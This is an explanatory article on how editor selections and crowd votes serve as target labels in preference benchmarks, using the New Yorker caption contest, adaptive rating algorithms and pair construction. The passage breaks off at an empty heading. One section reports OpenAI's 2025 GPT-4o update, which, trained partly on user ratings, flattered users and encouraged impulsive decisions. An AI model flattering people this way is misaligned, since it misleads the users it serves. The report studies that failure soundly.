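# Editor selections and crowd votes as target labels in preference-based AI evaluation

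## What a target label is and why a benchmark must choose one

Preference-based evaluation tests AI models on questions that have no provably correct answer. The model is given two jokes, two stories or two chatbot replies and must pick the one people preferred. People disagree, so whoever builds the test must first decide whose preference counts as the right answer, which is called the target label.

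The choice of target label can change a benchmark's result. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on entries to *The New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest. When the right answer was the caption that the magazine's editors had chosen, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 fine-tuned on the contest found it in 69.8% of pairs, and three human test-takers found it in 64.6%. When the right answer was a caption that a large crowd of readers had rated highly, the same three people found it in 83.7% of pairs and the best model, GPT-4, in 73.3%. Models therefore appear to have overtaken people at judging these jokes only when the editors' choices are the target.

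Three people took the test, two of whom helped write the study, and each answered 100 ranking questions divided between the two kinds of pair. Each human score is therefore uncertain by several points, so the model's five-point lead over people could be partly luck.

### Scoring a preference

In programming and much of mathematics, a program can check whether an answer is correct. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes a test that uses such checks. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's preferences.) The researchers took 32 responses to each prompt from a single language model and marked each one right or wrong automatically, for instance by running code against unit tests. They then measured how well other models' preferences matched those marks. They assumed that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an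 incorrect one, so the test didn't require expert judgments.

A caption can't be checked with a unit test. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, treat this as the main difference between creative work and mathematics or coding, because a joke needs an audience to succeed, while a proof can be right whatever its readers feel about it. But whether automatic checks are enough depends on what is being judged as well as the subject. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to predict which answers users accepted on a mathematics question site. Automatic correctness checks scored at most 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Written criteria, such as a brief and clear argument with no missing steps, reached about 0.65. Which answer people preferred was evidently a separate question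 from which answer passed the checks.

The usual score for a preference test is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model picks the item that the target label marks as better. Random guessing scores about 50%. For example, one cartoon in the caption data shows people with enormous mugs, and the model is correct if it picks the finalist caption, "Can you please pass the cow?", over the comparison caption, "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous."

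*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a formal definition, which in simplified notation is:

$$\text{accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(a,b)}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(r(a)-r(b)) = \operatorname{sign}(g(a)-g(b))\big]\Big]$$

Here *a* and *b* are the two items in a pair, *r* is the model's score for an item, and *g* is the item's score under the target label. The bracket equals 1 when the model and the label put the items in the same order and 0 otherwise, and accuracy is the average over pairs. Because only the order matters, a pair that split the judges almost evenly counts as much as one decided by a large majority.

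The formula does not determine *g*. If the crowd's scores replace the editors' choices, the same answers from the same model can receive a different mark. If both labels cover the same pairs, the two marks can differ by at most the share of pairs on which the labels disagree. If the pairs differ too, as they do in the caption benchmark, this limit does not apply.

### The editor label and the crowd label

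An editor label is a target label taken from the selections of one or a few editors or other expert judges. A crowd label comes from the votes or ratings of many people. The caption contest is unusual because it provides both for the same captions. Each week the magazine prints a cartoon without a caption, readers send in thousands of captions, and editors pick three finalists. For several hundred contests, readers have also rated entries online as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny.

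Hessel and colleagues reported pairwise accuracy separately for editor selections and crowd votes to "account for different audience tastes". NYAcc covers pairs whose preferred caption was an official New Yorker finalist, and CrowdAcc covers pairs whose preferred caption the crowd rated highly.

They also cautioned that the crowd's ranking may be the more statistically dependable target, because voters greatly outnumber editors. They added that editorial selections are not ground truth for funniness, that disagreement about what is funny is "expected and valid", and that the benchmark measures only average preferences, which may lean towards captions that resemble past winners.

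The statistical caution is easy to take too far, because a large group of voters gives a precise estimate only of its own average taste. If the voters share a weakness for puns, half a million ratings will reflect that weakness very accurately. The warning about ground truth applies to the crowd as much as to the editors, since neither group has special access to what is funny.

Other researchers working on the same contest have chosen different target labels. Zhou and colleagues treat the crowd's ranking as the truth that a model should learn. Spangher and colleagues follow a project rule against treating crowd ratings of humour as ground truth. They use the editors' pick as their label for expert judgement and keep the crowd's ratings as a separate label.

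A paper can also blur the distinction between editor selections and crowd votes. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranking task of Hessel and colleagues in one place as picking the caption that the crowd preferred, and elsewhere as a task built from finalist captions. It reports one combined score, which is 76.1% for its best model. Readers cannot tell from that figure alone how often the model agrees with editors and how often with the public.

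### Four reasons for a gap

When a model or a person scores differently under the two labels, the cause may be random noise, rater mistakes, how the designers built the test pairs, or a real difference in taste. These causes need different remedies, and several can act at once.

Label noise is random error that would change if the judging were repeated. Ask the same editors again next month, or draw a fresh set of voters, and some labels would flip. Suppose that noise flips the label in a share *q* of pairs. A test-taker who agrees with the underlying preference in a share *p* of pairs will then score, on average,

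$$p(1-2q)+q$$

which is closer to 50% than *p* is. As long as *q* stays below one half, noise pulls every score towards guessing but leaves the order of the test-takers alone, luck aside.

The caption result does not fit that pattern well. Noise that flipped 28% of the editors' labels would account for the drop in the human score from 83.7% to 64.6%. The same noise would lower GPT-4's score from 73.3% to about 60%, but GPT-4 scored 68.2% on the editors' pairs. So noise alone probably does not explain why models beat people under one label and lose under the other. The calculation assumes that the two sets of pairs were otherwise equally hard, and it relies on a small human sample.

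A rater makes a mistake when they miss something and would change their answer if it were pointed out. With captions, this mostly means not getting the joke. Hessel and colleagues remark that people who don't get a New Yorker cartoon have often failed to see how the picture and the words connect. When one of them wrote explanations for 651 of the jokes, they had to leave out captions that the writer did not understand. Adding raters helps only if they miss different things. A caption with an allusion that most of the public misses will lose votes however many people vote.

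The way test pairs are built can create a gap even where editors and crowd have the same taste, because a weak comparison caption makes the question easy. The five caption experts recruited by Zhou and colleagues agreed with the crowd 78% of the time, on average, when one caption came from the top of the crowd's ranking and the other from around rank 1,000. When the captions came from around ranks 30 and 300, the same experts' agreement with the same crowd label was 61.6%.

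Pairs can also suffer from leakage, where a cue unrelated to quality reveals the right answer. Spangher and colleagues found this in caption data they had assembled themselves. The finalists, taken from the magazine, had typographic quotation marks, while the other entries, taken from a research platform, had straight ones or none. A simple classifier scored 0.996 at separating the two groups, where guessing gives 0.5. Its score fell to 0.730 after a first round of data cleaning.

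Something in the captions' wording may also have helped models in the earlier benchmark. A model that Hessel and colleagues trained on the captions alone matched the editors' choice in 64.5% of pairs, as often as the people who could see the cartoon. The model may have picked up verbal polish, which editors presumably reward, or equally, traces of how the captions were selected or prepared.

A systematic difference remains after these three. It is a gap between two groups' judgements that persists no matter how many members of each group one asks. Much recent work argues that researchers have been too quick to dismiss such gaps as noise. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends this argument from ordinary annotators to experts, and treats their disagreement as part of what a study should explain, although the usual practice is to remove it from the data.

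Developers who train AI to classify online comments as toxic usually settle disagreement among annotators by majority vote, which silently overrides minority groups. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that predicts how each annotator would judge a comment. When 18 moderators of online communities chose whose predicted judgements should decide, their choices changed the classification of 14% of comments.

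For captions, Vural and colleagues report the most striking sign of a difference in taste. Their expert, a professional with long experience of the contest, scored 100% on the ranking task built from finalists, but 60% and 40% on two sets of pairs labelled by crowd rank. Their explanation is that experts look for originality and craft while the crowd favours what is widely accessible.

That may be right, but the evidence is thin. It comes from a single expert, who belongs to the research team, and the study did not test the explanation. The five experts in the study by Zhou and colleagues agreed with the crowd much more than 60% of the time on similar pairs with a wide gap in rank. Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor and a co-author of both papers, did best, at about 85%. An editor's taste and the public's evidently can agree across most of the range of quality and differ only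 among captions that are all fairly good, which are the ones editors have to choose from.

### Ranking and training AI systems

Developers face the same choice of label whenever they use human preference to compare AI systems. The public leaderboard LMArena uses a crowd label. A visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two randomly selected models side by side, and votes for the better one. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses a release of about 136,000 such votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025. The voters are anonymous and the release contains no demographic data, so the language of the prompt is the only clue to which group a voter belongs to.

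Benchmarks for creative writing also use pairwise accuracy. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 general-purpose language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%, not far above chance. Models trained specifically to predict preferences averaged 58.2%. It is impossible to tell from a low score alone whether the models are poor judges of writing or have consistent preferences that differ from those of the people whose choices set the labels.

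The choice of label also affects the models trained with it. A reward model learns from human preferences to score outputs, and developers use its scores to train another model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* notes that researchers evaluate reward models primarily by accuracy on ranked pairs, so whoever supplied the ranking influences which reward model looks best. Spangher and colleagues warn that a reward model with poor taste will push the systems trained on it toward poor taste. In their data on academic papers, the features that predict citations, a kind of crowd label, overlap only partly (rank correlation 0.47) with those that predict prizes, which small committees award.

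OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which the company had to choose between expert and user judgements. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgement and launched the update.

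The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days, called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

This episode doesn't cleanly compare expert judgment with crowd ratings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and could say only that the ratings had probably contributed to the flattery. The experts hadn't identified the flattery either, and had complained instead about tone and style. But their unease was a sign of a fault that the users' approval had hidden, and OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on such qualitative signals even when user tests look good.

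## How editors' picks and crowd scores are produced

The online ratings and the editors' choice of finalists are stages of the same weekly process, which ends with a readers' vote for the winner. In recent years the editors have looked at the ratings before choosing finalists, so the crowd and editor labels are not independent.

### One cartoon from submission to winner

Estimates of how many captions readers submit each week range from 4,000 to 10,000. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) released more than 250 million of the contest's ratings and works with about 6,000 captions per contest. It reports that the magazine's staff filter the entries before the public sees them.

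The remaining captions go onto a public web page. A visitor sees the cartoon with one caption under it and clicks "unfunny", "somewhat funny" or "funny", which count as 1, 2 and 3 points. The page then shows the same cartoon with another caption, and this repeats until the visitor stops. *NEXT* describes the crowdsourcing system from the University of Wisconsin–Madison that runs the page.

Most of the votes are harsh. Rachel Perlman, the magazine's deputy cartoon editor, told Caroline Mimbs Nyce in an undated newsletter interview, reposted as *New Yorker Yacks and Yucks*, that people mainly click "unfunny". The three highest averages for contest 514 in Hugging Face's *newyorker oogiri caption* dataset are 1.920, 1.913 and 1.899, so even the top-rated caption fell just short of "somewhat funny".

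Perlman and the cartoon editor, Emma Allen, then pick the three finalists, referring to the hundred or so captions that readers rated highest. They apply rules that voters don't. If fewer than five people submit exactly the same very funny joke, the earliest entrant becomes the finalist. When several people have a similar idea, phrasing matters a lot. For a cartoon of a fish reading a book out of water, the editors preferred "Obviously, the light is better up here" to "The light's probably better."

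Originality counts too. A cartoon of a hammerhead shark playing poker drew many "card shark" captions, and Perlman objected that the joke was a pun and wasn't unique. Entrants often submit the same joke. In *Inside Jokes*, Shahaf, Horvitz and Mankoff (2015) found that 1,096 entrants (17%) had joked about a "hybrid" in response to a cartoon of a car salesman with a creature that was part car and part animal.

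Editors can pass over a good joke because a hundred people sent it in, so a finalist is not always the caption they found funniest. A model given only two captions has no information about how many people submitted each joke, and could fail to predict the editors' choice without misjudging the humour.

The magazine prints the three finalists, and readers choose the winner by voting online. This vote is separate from the earlier ratings and was much smaller in 2013, when Bob Mankoff, then the cartoon editor, put it at about 1,500 voters in KQED's *Why The New Yorker's Caption Contest Is So Inconsistent*. Howard Brody, a finalist who came third, told KQED that the caption listed first wins half the time, when chance would give it a third. This is a losing finalist's estimate, but if it is right, the order of the captions affects the vote, which makes the vote a less reliable measure of humour.

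### How editors managed without online ratings

The contest began as an annual feature and became weekly on April 25, 2005. Lawrence Wood, a frequent winner, describes the original judging in a book excerpt, Macmillan's *How It All Began* (2024). Mankoff's assistant read all 5,000 to 10,000 entries and kept about fifty. Mankoff chose the best ten and sent them to the magazine's other editors, who rated each one "funny", "somewhat funny" or "not funny". He tallied the ratings and selected three finalists from the highest-rated captions. Nobody learned the entrants' names until the finalists had been chosen.

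The assistants found ways to narrow down the entries. Zachary Kanin put them into a spreadsheet and sorted them by length. He deleted the jokes about the insurance company Geico, which usually numbered about 500, and grouped the rest by common phrases to find the best version of each joke.

Mankoff described his rules of thumb to KQED in 2013. He drew random samples of 100 captions and kept looking until something struck him. He weeded out very common jokes. One program sorted captions by length and by how often their phrases recurred, and another showed him the last word so he could see whether the punch line was there. He thought shorter captions were generally better, as were those whose last word had some verve. He conceded that a better method probably existed, but said a weekly magazine didn't have the resources for it.

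These habits affected the editor label. A caption that a tired assistant skimmed past gets the same "not chosen" label as one that the editors considered and rejected. The preference for short captions with a strong last word may also help explain why a model that never saw the cartoons matched the editors' choices fairly often in the benchmark by Hessel and colleagues.

The old editor label also reflected many editors' opinions. About 40 editors rated the last ten or so captions on almost the same scale that readers use now, and Mankoff then made the final choice.

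By 2016 Mankoff's assistant, Colin Stokes, was spending eight hours a week on the first cut, and Mankoff worried that Stokes would go "humor blind". Mankoff had already tried automation with Shahaf and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Their program picked the funnier of two captions 64% of the time when the captions made different jokes. But to find all ten of a judge's favourites, an editor would have had to read the program's top 55.8% of captions on average, saving less than half the reading. *How New Yorker cartoons could teach computers to be funny*, a 2016 article republished by the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery, reported that the program was not good enough for Mankoff to use, and he turned to readers instead.

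### How adaptive sampling works

The contest collects about 780,000 ratings a week, according to Zhang and colleagues. If these were divided equally among 6,000 captions, each would get 130, and most ratings would go to captions that almost nobody likes. Robert Nowak, the engineer who led the Wisconsin team, wanted to steer voters towards the funniest captions, so his system uses adaptive sampling, which more often shows captions that are already rated well.

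A system that favours captions with the highest average ratings might never again show a good caption that its first three voters happened to dislike. The usual solution is to favour captions with a high upper confidence bound, which is the highest true average a caption could plausibly have, given its ratings so far. This bound is still high after three bad ratings, because three ratings are weak evidence, but it is low after a hundred, when the system can safely stop showing the caption.

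Early contests used an algorithm called lil'UCB. Later ones used a method that Mankoff, Nowak and Tánczos (2017), in *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing*, named lil-KLUCB and that the contest's documentation lists as KL-LUCB. It works as follows:

1. Collect one rating for every caption, and convert ratings to 0, ½ or 1.
2. Calculate each caption's average, with a lower and an upper bound on its true value.
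3. Find the leader, which is the caption with the highest average, and the challenger, which is the other caption with the highest upper bound.
4. Collect another rating for each of these two and recalculate their averages and bounds.
5. Repeat until the leader's lower bound is above the challenger's upper bound, then declare the leader the funniest.

In simplified notation, the upper bound for caption *i* is

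$$U_i=\max\left\{m\geq\hat\mu_i:\;D(\hat\mu_i,m)\leq\frac{c\,\log\big(\kappa\log_2(2T_i)/\delta\big)}{T_i}\right\}$$

where

$$D(x,m)=x\log\frac{x}{m}+(1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-m}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_i$ is the caption's average so far, $T_i$ is its number of ratings, δ is the risk of error the designers accept, and *c* and κ are constants. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the "KL" in the name), which measures how surprising an average of *x* would be if the true average were *m*. As ratings accumulate, the right-hand side of the inequality shrinks, so the upper bound moves closer to the observed average.

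Older methods allowed for the largest variance that ratings could have. But when nearly everyone agrees that a caption is unfunny, its ratings hardly vary, and the KL bound is tighter. Suppose a caption averages 0.05 after 100 ratings and the right-hand side equals 0.05. The older type of bound, which replaces *D* with $2(x-m)^2$, gives an upper bound of about 0.21. The KL upper bound is about 0.15, so the algorithm can dismiss the caption sooner.

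In simulations with 1,000 items, Mankoff and colleagues found that the KL bounds cut the number of ratings needed by roughly 20% to 30%. Items in the bottom half received only 15% to 25% of the ratings. With real caption data, the gain was clear in contest 512, where the best caption averaged 0.8, but the methods performed about equally well in contest 558, where the best caption averaged 0.536.

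### Uneven counts and biased averages

Adaptive sampling collects far more ratings for captions near the top of a contest than for those near the bottom. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 821 ratings per caption in the top 5% and about 85 in the bottom half. In a contest with 6,000 entries, the top 300 captions would together receive about as many ratings as the bottom 3,000. The crowd's scores are therefore most precise near the top, where precision matters most for the contest.

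The averages can also be biased, which is a separate problem from having few ratings. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that when a method favours options that have done well so far, each option's recorded average tends to be too low. The proof covers lil'UCB, and the same reasoning should apply to its successor, which also gives more ratings to captions that start well.

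A small example from their paper, adapted to captions, shows why. Two captions would each amuse exactly half of all voters. Each gets one rating, 1 for funny or 0 for unfunny, and whichever is ahead then gets a second rating, with ties going to the first caption. Both true averages are 0.5, but each caption's recorded average comes out at 0.4375 when averaged over many repetitions. A caption with a lucky start tends to get another rating, which pulls its average back towards 0.5, while one with an unlucky start may get no more, so its low score stands.

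Over a long vote, the bias affects the best captions least. When Nie and colleagues simulated lil'UCB, the bias soon vanished for the best option but persisted for the others. In their analysis, it is worst for options some way behind the leader but still in contention, because a few bad ratings can decide whether an option gets more ratings. In the caption data, the bias could easily change the order of two captions with similar averages, but it is unlikely to put a very poor caption above an excellent one.

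Selecting the highest of several thousand average scores tends to favor captions that were rated highly partly by chance, so a winning score may be too high even when the typical score is slightly low.

Some contests collected ratings by random sampling, which avoids the bias that comes from favouring early successes. NEXT's *Crowdsourcing interface* page lists contests 497 to 519 and contest 559 as having both random and adaptive ratings, and contest 540 as having only non-adaptive ratings. It describes all the others as purely adaptive. The list is incomplete, because *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019) uses contest 641, from December 2018, which showed voters 9,061 captions uniformly at random, each about 155 times. Building a crowd label therefore requires checking how each contest was run.

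### How much the ratings decide

Accounts differ on how much the crowd's ratings determine the finalists. Zhang and colleagues write that the editors base their decision on the ratings, which fits Perlman's description. The Christian Science Monitor similarly reported in 2024 that the cartoon department reviews the top vote-getters and narrows them down.

An article from about 2017 in the Madison newspaper Isthmus, reposted by the University of Wisconsin, described a different procedure. It reported that the contest had used the algorithm since November 2015 and that the three top-rated captions went straight into the magazine for the final vote. If so, the finalists from those years would reflect no editorial judgement beyond the first filter, and their "editor label" would actually be a crowd label.

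The newspaper probably simplified. Nowak, whom it interviewed, wrote in his 2017 paper with Mankoff and Tánczos that *The New Yorker* selects the three finalists. But that paper doesn't explain how the magazine's editors used the ratings, so the editors may have followed the crowd more closely in the early years than Perlman and Allen did later. Researchers could test this with the public data by checking how often the finalists were the crowd's top three.

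The starting date is also slightly uncertain. Isthmus gives November 2015, but the 2016 article republished by the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery describes several months of quiet testing on past winners and finalists before the public launch. The editors had already chosen those winners and finalists, so the test ratings could not have influenced their choices.

As of 2026, the contest still has three finalists and a vote to rank them. In Attempted Bloggery's *Annals of Captioning* (2026), a blogger describes becoming a finalist in contest 969 and finishing third. He estimates that 5,000 to 10,000 people enter each week. He doesn't explain how the editors chose him, so Perlman's account remains the best guide to that step.

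Under her procedure, nearly every finalist comes from roughly the best-rated 2% of entries. A test that compares finalists with ordinary entries will therefore show that editors and crowd agree, partly because the crowd chose which captions the editors would look at. The editors may never consider a caption that depends on an allusion most voters miss. They can depart from the public's taste mainly when choosing among the top hundred.

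Contests from before the change offer a cleaner comparison, because the editors had no public ratings to consult. In *Humor in Collective Discourse*, Radev, Stent and colleagues (2015) took 50 of these contests and paired the finalists with each other and with captions picked by automatic methods. Seven paid online workers judged each pair. On average, the eventual winner received 1.78 more votes than its opponent, the runner-up 1.54 more, the third-placed caption 0.89 more, and captions from the best automatic method 0.70 more.

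The editors could find captions that an independent crowd liked, and that crowd ranked the finalists in the same order as the magazine's readers had. The test provides little evidence about finer differences in taste, because most of the opposing captions were chosen using crude formulas, such as picking the most negative caption or the one with the oddest formatting.

### What the two labels record

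The published editor label for a contest consists of three captions. It doesn't rank them or score the thousands of others, so a caption that narrowly missed selection gets the same label as the worst entry. The editors also don't judge the same contest twice, so nobody can measure how many of the three they would choose again, which is needed to estimate label noise.

The crowd label for each caption is an average of many separate judgements. NEXT's public data files also contain the individual responses, including when each was made and how long the voter took. Researchers can use these to estimate random error or to recalculate the scores in another way, but they need to read the notes to know what voters were asked. In contest 560, some voters rated how original each caption was, but the summary file stores their answers in columns named "funny", "somewhat_funny" and "unfunny".

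Much less is known about the voters. The magazine's contest page links to the rating page, so regular readers and contest entrants are probably well represented. Entrants have a reason to mark down their rivals. The data notes include no age, nationality or other personal details that could be used to compare voters with the magazine's readership or the wider public.

The number of voters is unknown because NEXT assigns a new participant number at each visit. One person who visits ten times is recorded as ten participants. If visitors rated an average of 100 captions per visit, 780,000 ratings would represent 7,800 visits, which could come from several thousand occasional voters or a much smaller group of frequent ones.

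## How the picks and scores become test questions

A list of finalists or a table of ratings identifies good captions, but a pairwise test also needs a worse caption to pair with each one. The choice of that worse caption largely determines how hard the question is. Hessel and colleagues chose these captions differently for older and newer contests, so NYAcc and CrowdAcc differ in this way as well as in whose taste they reflect.

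### Building a pair

Their benchmark covers 704 contests. About 250 of these, from contest 508 onwards, have crowd ratings. The older ones have finalists and a large pool of unrated entries. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the preferred captions. These are the editors' three finalists, where known, plus three captions from the crowd's top five in contests with ratings. A program groups the top five by meaning, and one caption from each group goes into the test, so that the three are not versions of one joke.
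2. Delete exact duplicates from the other entries.
3. Narrow the pool of possible comparison captions. In contests with ratings, discard the top third and the bottom third by average rating. In older contests, discard the quarter of entries that a text-only model scores lowest.
4. Thin out repeated jokes by grouping similar captions and keeping one from each group, which removes about 30% of the pool. For a cartoon of two monsters eating buildings in New York, this step reduced 100 "tastes like chicken" jokes to one.
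5. For each preferred caption, draw a comparison caption with a similar length, a similar amount of punctuation and a similar quality score from the text-only model, but a different meaning.

The text-only model scores a caption without any information about the cartoon. Hessel and colleagues trained it on the 1,000 best-rated and 1,000 worst-rated captions from each of 253 contests. In validation, it distinguished the two groups 65% of the time. It was better at finding bad captions than good ones. Of the ten captions it scored lowest, 83% came from the bottom group, while 77% of the ten it scored highest came from the top group.

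Many of the captions it discards would make very easy questions. Some are full of typos, and one includes the entrant's name, state and email address.

Because the model learned from crowd ratings, the public's taste affects even the editor pairs by influencing which captions are paired against the finalists.

### Two invented pairs

Suppose a cartoon shows a dragon in a dentist's chair, and readers send in 6,000 different captions. In a contest with ratings, "Have you been smoking?" ranks third with the crowd, averaging 1.85 out of 3, and becomes a preferred caption. Its comparison caption must come from the middle third, roughly ranks 2,001 to 4,000, and might be "Is this your first visit?", which averages 1.25. The two are about the same length, and each has one question mark. In this CrowdAcc pair, the preferred caption must have the higher crowd rating because the ratings determined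 both choices.

Suppose the same cartoon ran in 2010, before the online ratings. The editors chose "No gas for this one." as a finalist and passed over "Have you been smoking?" because 40 people had sent it in. Removing duplicates leaves one copy of the smoking joke in the pool, and without ratings nothing marks it as a crowd favourite. If the procedure draws it as the comparison caption for a NYAcc pair, most readers might prefer the caption that is scored as wrong.

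### Why editor pairs may be harder

The published totals give a rough count of each kind of pair. There are about 2,600 ranking pairs in all. Some 25 early contests lack the entries needed for comparison captions. The other 430 or so older contests have three editor pairs each, or nearly 1,300 pairs. The 250 or so newer contests supply about 750 crowd pairs. The remaining 570 or so pairs must be editor pairs from newer contests.

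On this estimate, about 70% of the pairs have an editor label, and about 70% of those come from contests without crowd ratings. CrowdAcc comes entirely from newer contests.

The comparison captions are probably stronger in older contests than in newer ones. The filter for older contests removes only the bottom quarter of entries, so the contest's top third would make up 44% of the remaining captions if the filter worked perfectly and 33% if it did no better than chance. In newer contests the share is zero because the whole top third is removed. Matching on estimated quality probably raises the share in older contests further, since finalists tend to be well written and are therefore matched with other well-written captions.

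Editor pairs from newer contests fall in between. Their comparison captions come from the middle third, and the editors usually choose finalists from the hundred or so best-rated entries, so the finalist nearly always has the higher crowd rating. The procedure doesn't guarantee this, however. The size of the lead also varies, since a finalist the crowd ranked ninetieth is closer in rating to a mid-ranked caption than one of the crowd's top five is.

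The human score fell from 83.7% on crowd pairs to 64.6% on editor pairs, perhaps partly because the editor questions were harder. The five experts tested by Zhou and colleagues scored 16 points lower when the gap in crowd rank was smaller, even though the labels came from the same crowd. A similar effect could account for much of the 19-point drop, but these results don't show how much.

The age of the contests probably matters less. In a separate task, Hessel and colleagues had models pick the caption written for each cartoon from five options. The two models they examined were only very slightly more accurate on later contests, with correlations between date and accuracy of 0.07 and 0.08.

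Hessel and colleagues took CrowdAcc's preferred captions from top-rated entries that the editors had not picked, so a caption that both groups favoured counts towards NYAcc only. For a fairer test, a designer could take a finalist and a crowd favourite from the same contest and compare each of them with the same third caption.

### What a model can tell without the cartoon

Hessel and colleagues trained a version of Google's T5-11B on the captions alone. It scored 59.4% on CrowdAcc and 64.5% on NYAcc. Their fine-tuned GPT-3, which also read a description of the cartoon, reached 69.8% on NYAcc. The captions alone were therefore enough to achieve nearly three quarters of GPT-3's lead over guessing on NYAcc.

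The same caption-only model did no better than chance at matching captions to cartoons, scoring 19.4% where guessing gives 20%. Each caption in the matching task appears once as the right answer and four times as a wrong one, so a model can't tell from the wording alone whether it is correct. In the ranking task, however, a finalist is always the right answer, so anything finalists have in common can help a model identify them.

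The finalists surely share some qualities of good writing, but some of their other similarities may be leakage. For example, a copy editor may add a full stop to a finalist before it goes into the magazine, while the other entries stay as their writers typed them. A model could then learn to identify finalists by their full stops.

Spangher and colleagues measured the leakage in their own caption data with AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take one finalist and one other entry at random, and let a classifier give each a score *s*. AUC is the probability that the finalist gets the higher score, with ties counting as half:

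$$\text{AUC}=P\big(s_{\text{finalist}}>s_{\text{other}}\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s_{\text{finalist}}=s_{\text{other}}\big)$$

AUC is the pairwise accuracy a classifier would achieve if every finalist were paired with every non-finalist. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A first clean-up lowered their classifier's AUC from 0.996 to 0.730, but differences in punctuation remained. Among finalists, 85% ended with a full stop and 1.6% contained exclamation marks, compared with 69% and 12% of other entries. Someone who always chose the caption that ended with a full stop, and guessed at random when both or neither did, would pick the finalist in 58% of random pairs. Choosing the caption without exclamation marks in the same way would pick the finalist in about 55%.

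These two cues may not both be leakage. A copy editor can easily add a full stop, but editors may dislike exclamation marks, in which case a model that avoids them has learned something about the editors' taste. The captions' words were much less predictive, with an AUC of about 0.565. Spangher and colleagues warn that comparisons on this task can be off by several hundredths because the evaluation set has only 528 captions.

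This does not prove that the older benchmark leaks. Spangher and colleagues excluded it from their collection because it includes images, and assembled their caption data separately. Hessel and colleagues had also matched each pair on the amount of punctuation, which should weaken such cues but may not remove them, since a full stop and an exclamation mark each count as one mark.

The caption-only model's five-point higher score on editor pairs would fit a copy-editing leak, because a finalist may come from the printed magazine, whereas both captions in a crowd pair come from the same file of reader entries. But there are other possible explanations. By the estimate above, the model had about two and a half times as many editor pairs as crowd pairs to learn from. Matching also makes the task harder mainly on crowd pairs. The quality scores used for matching came from a model trained on crowd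 ratings, so matching removes much of the wording that predicts the crowd's choice but may leave wording that appeals especially to editors.

Hessel and colleagues released their data, so other researchers can test for leakage. One test would be to count each punctuation mark in the finalists and the comparison captions, then train a classifier on formatting alone. Another would be to put all the captions into one plain format and retrain the caption-only model. If its NYAcc fell from 64.5% towards 50%, formatting was responsible, but if it barely changed, the model had probably found a real difference in wording. Neither caption in the published example with the enormous mugs has suspicious formatting, though one pair is weak evidence about 2,600.

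### Other ways to build the questions

Before the online ratings existed, Radev and colleagues paid workers to compare the two captions in each pair, so each label applied to that exact pair. In later benchmarks, the labels come from judgements of captions shown one at a time, or from the editors' choice among a whole week's entries.

Zhou and colleagues used only the crowd's ranking, not the editors' picks, for both their easier pairs, with a wide gap in rank, and their harder pairs, with a narrow gap. They drew on 379 contests and kept 100 of them for testing.

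*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) turned the easier version into a question with ten options. The benchmark tests general reasoning, and the caption task is one of its 23 tasks. Each of the 200 caption questions mixes one top-ten caption with others ranked 1000 to 1009, and the model reads GPT-4o's description of the cartoon. In one example, two people are drinking wine in a restaurant and one is wearing a suit of armour. The right answer is "This is not what I expected when you said you were middle aged." The wrong answers include "Sorry. It's laundry day."

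| Test | Right answer | Wrong answer | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYAcc, newer contests | An editors' finalist | Middle third of crowd ratings | 50% |
| NYAcc, older contests | An editors' finalist | Any entry outside the quarter with the lowest text-only scores | 50% |
| CrowdAcc | One of the crowd's top five | Middle third of crowd ratings | 50% |
| Wide gap in rank | Crowd rank 1–10 | Crowd rank 1000–1009 | 50% |
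| Narrow gap in rank | Crowd rank 30–39 | Crowd rank 300–309 | 50% |
| Ten options | Crowd rank 1–10 | Nine captions from crowd ranks 1000–1009 | 10% |

Zhou and colleagues write that they adopted the ranking task of Hessel and colleagues, but the two designs are quite different. In a contest with 6,000 entries, a caption ranked 1,000th is in the best sixth, well above the middle third that supplies the comparison captions for CrowdAcc. The captions in Zhou and colleagues' easier pairs are therefore closer in rank than those in the CrowdAcc pairs. But Zhou and colleagues don't describe matching captions for length, punctuation or estimated quality, so cues that Hessel and colleagues tried to remove may still help a model. It is hard to say which test is easier overall, and a model's accuracy on one shouldn't be read as progress on the other.

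The ten-option scores look much worse than the pairwise ones, but mostly because there are more chances to be wrong. Kazemi and colleagues note that GPT-4 Turbo had managed about 70% on pairs. Suppose that a model's scores for top captions and for weaker ones follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Winning 70% of pairs means that the curves' centres are *d* = 0.74 standard deviations apart. The chance that the top caption beats all nine others is then

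$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^9\,dx\approx 0.26$$

where φ is the bell curve's density and Φ(*x*) is the chance that one weaker caption scores below *x*. The best model in their test, GPT-4o, scored 23%. That is about what one would expect from a model with roughly the same ability to judge captions as before.

### One benchmark described in several ways

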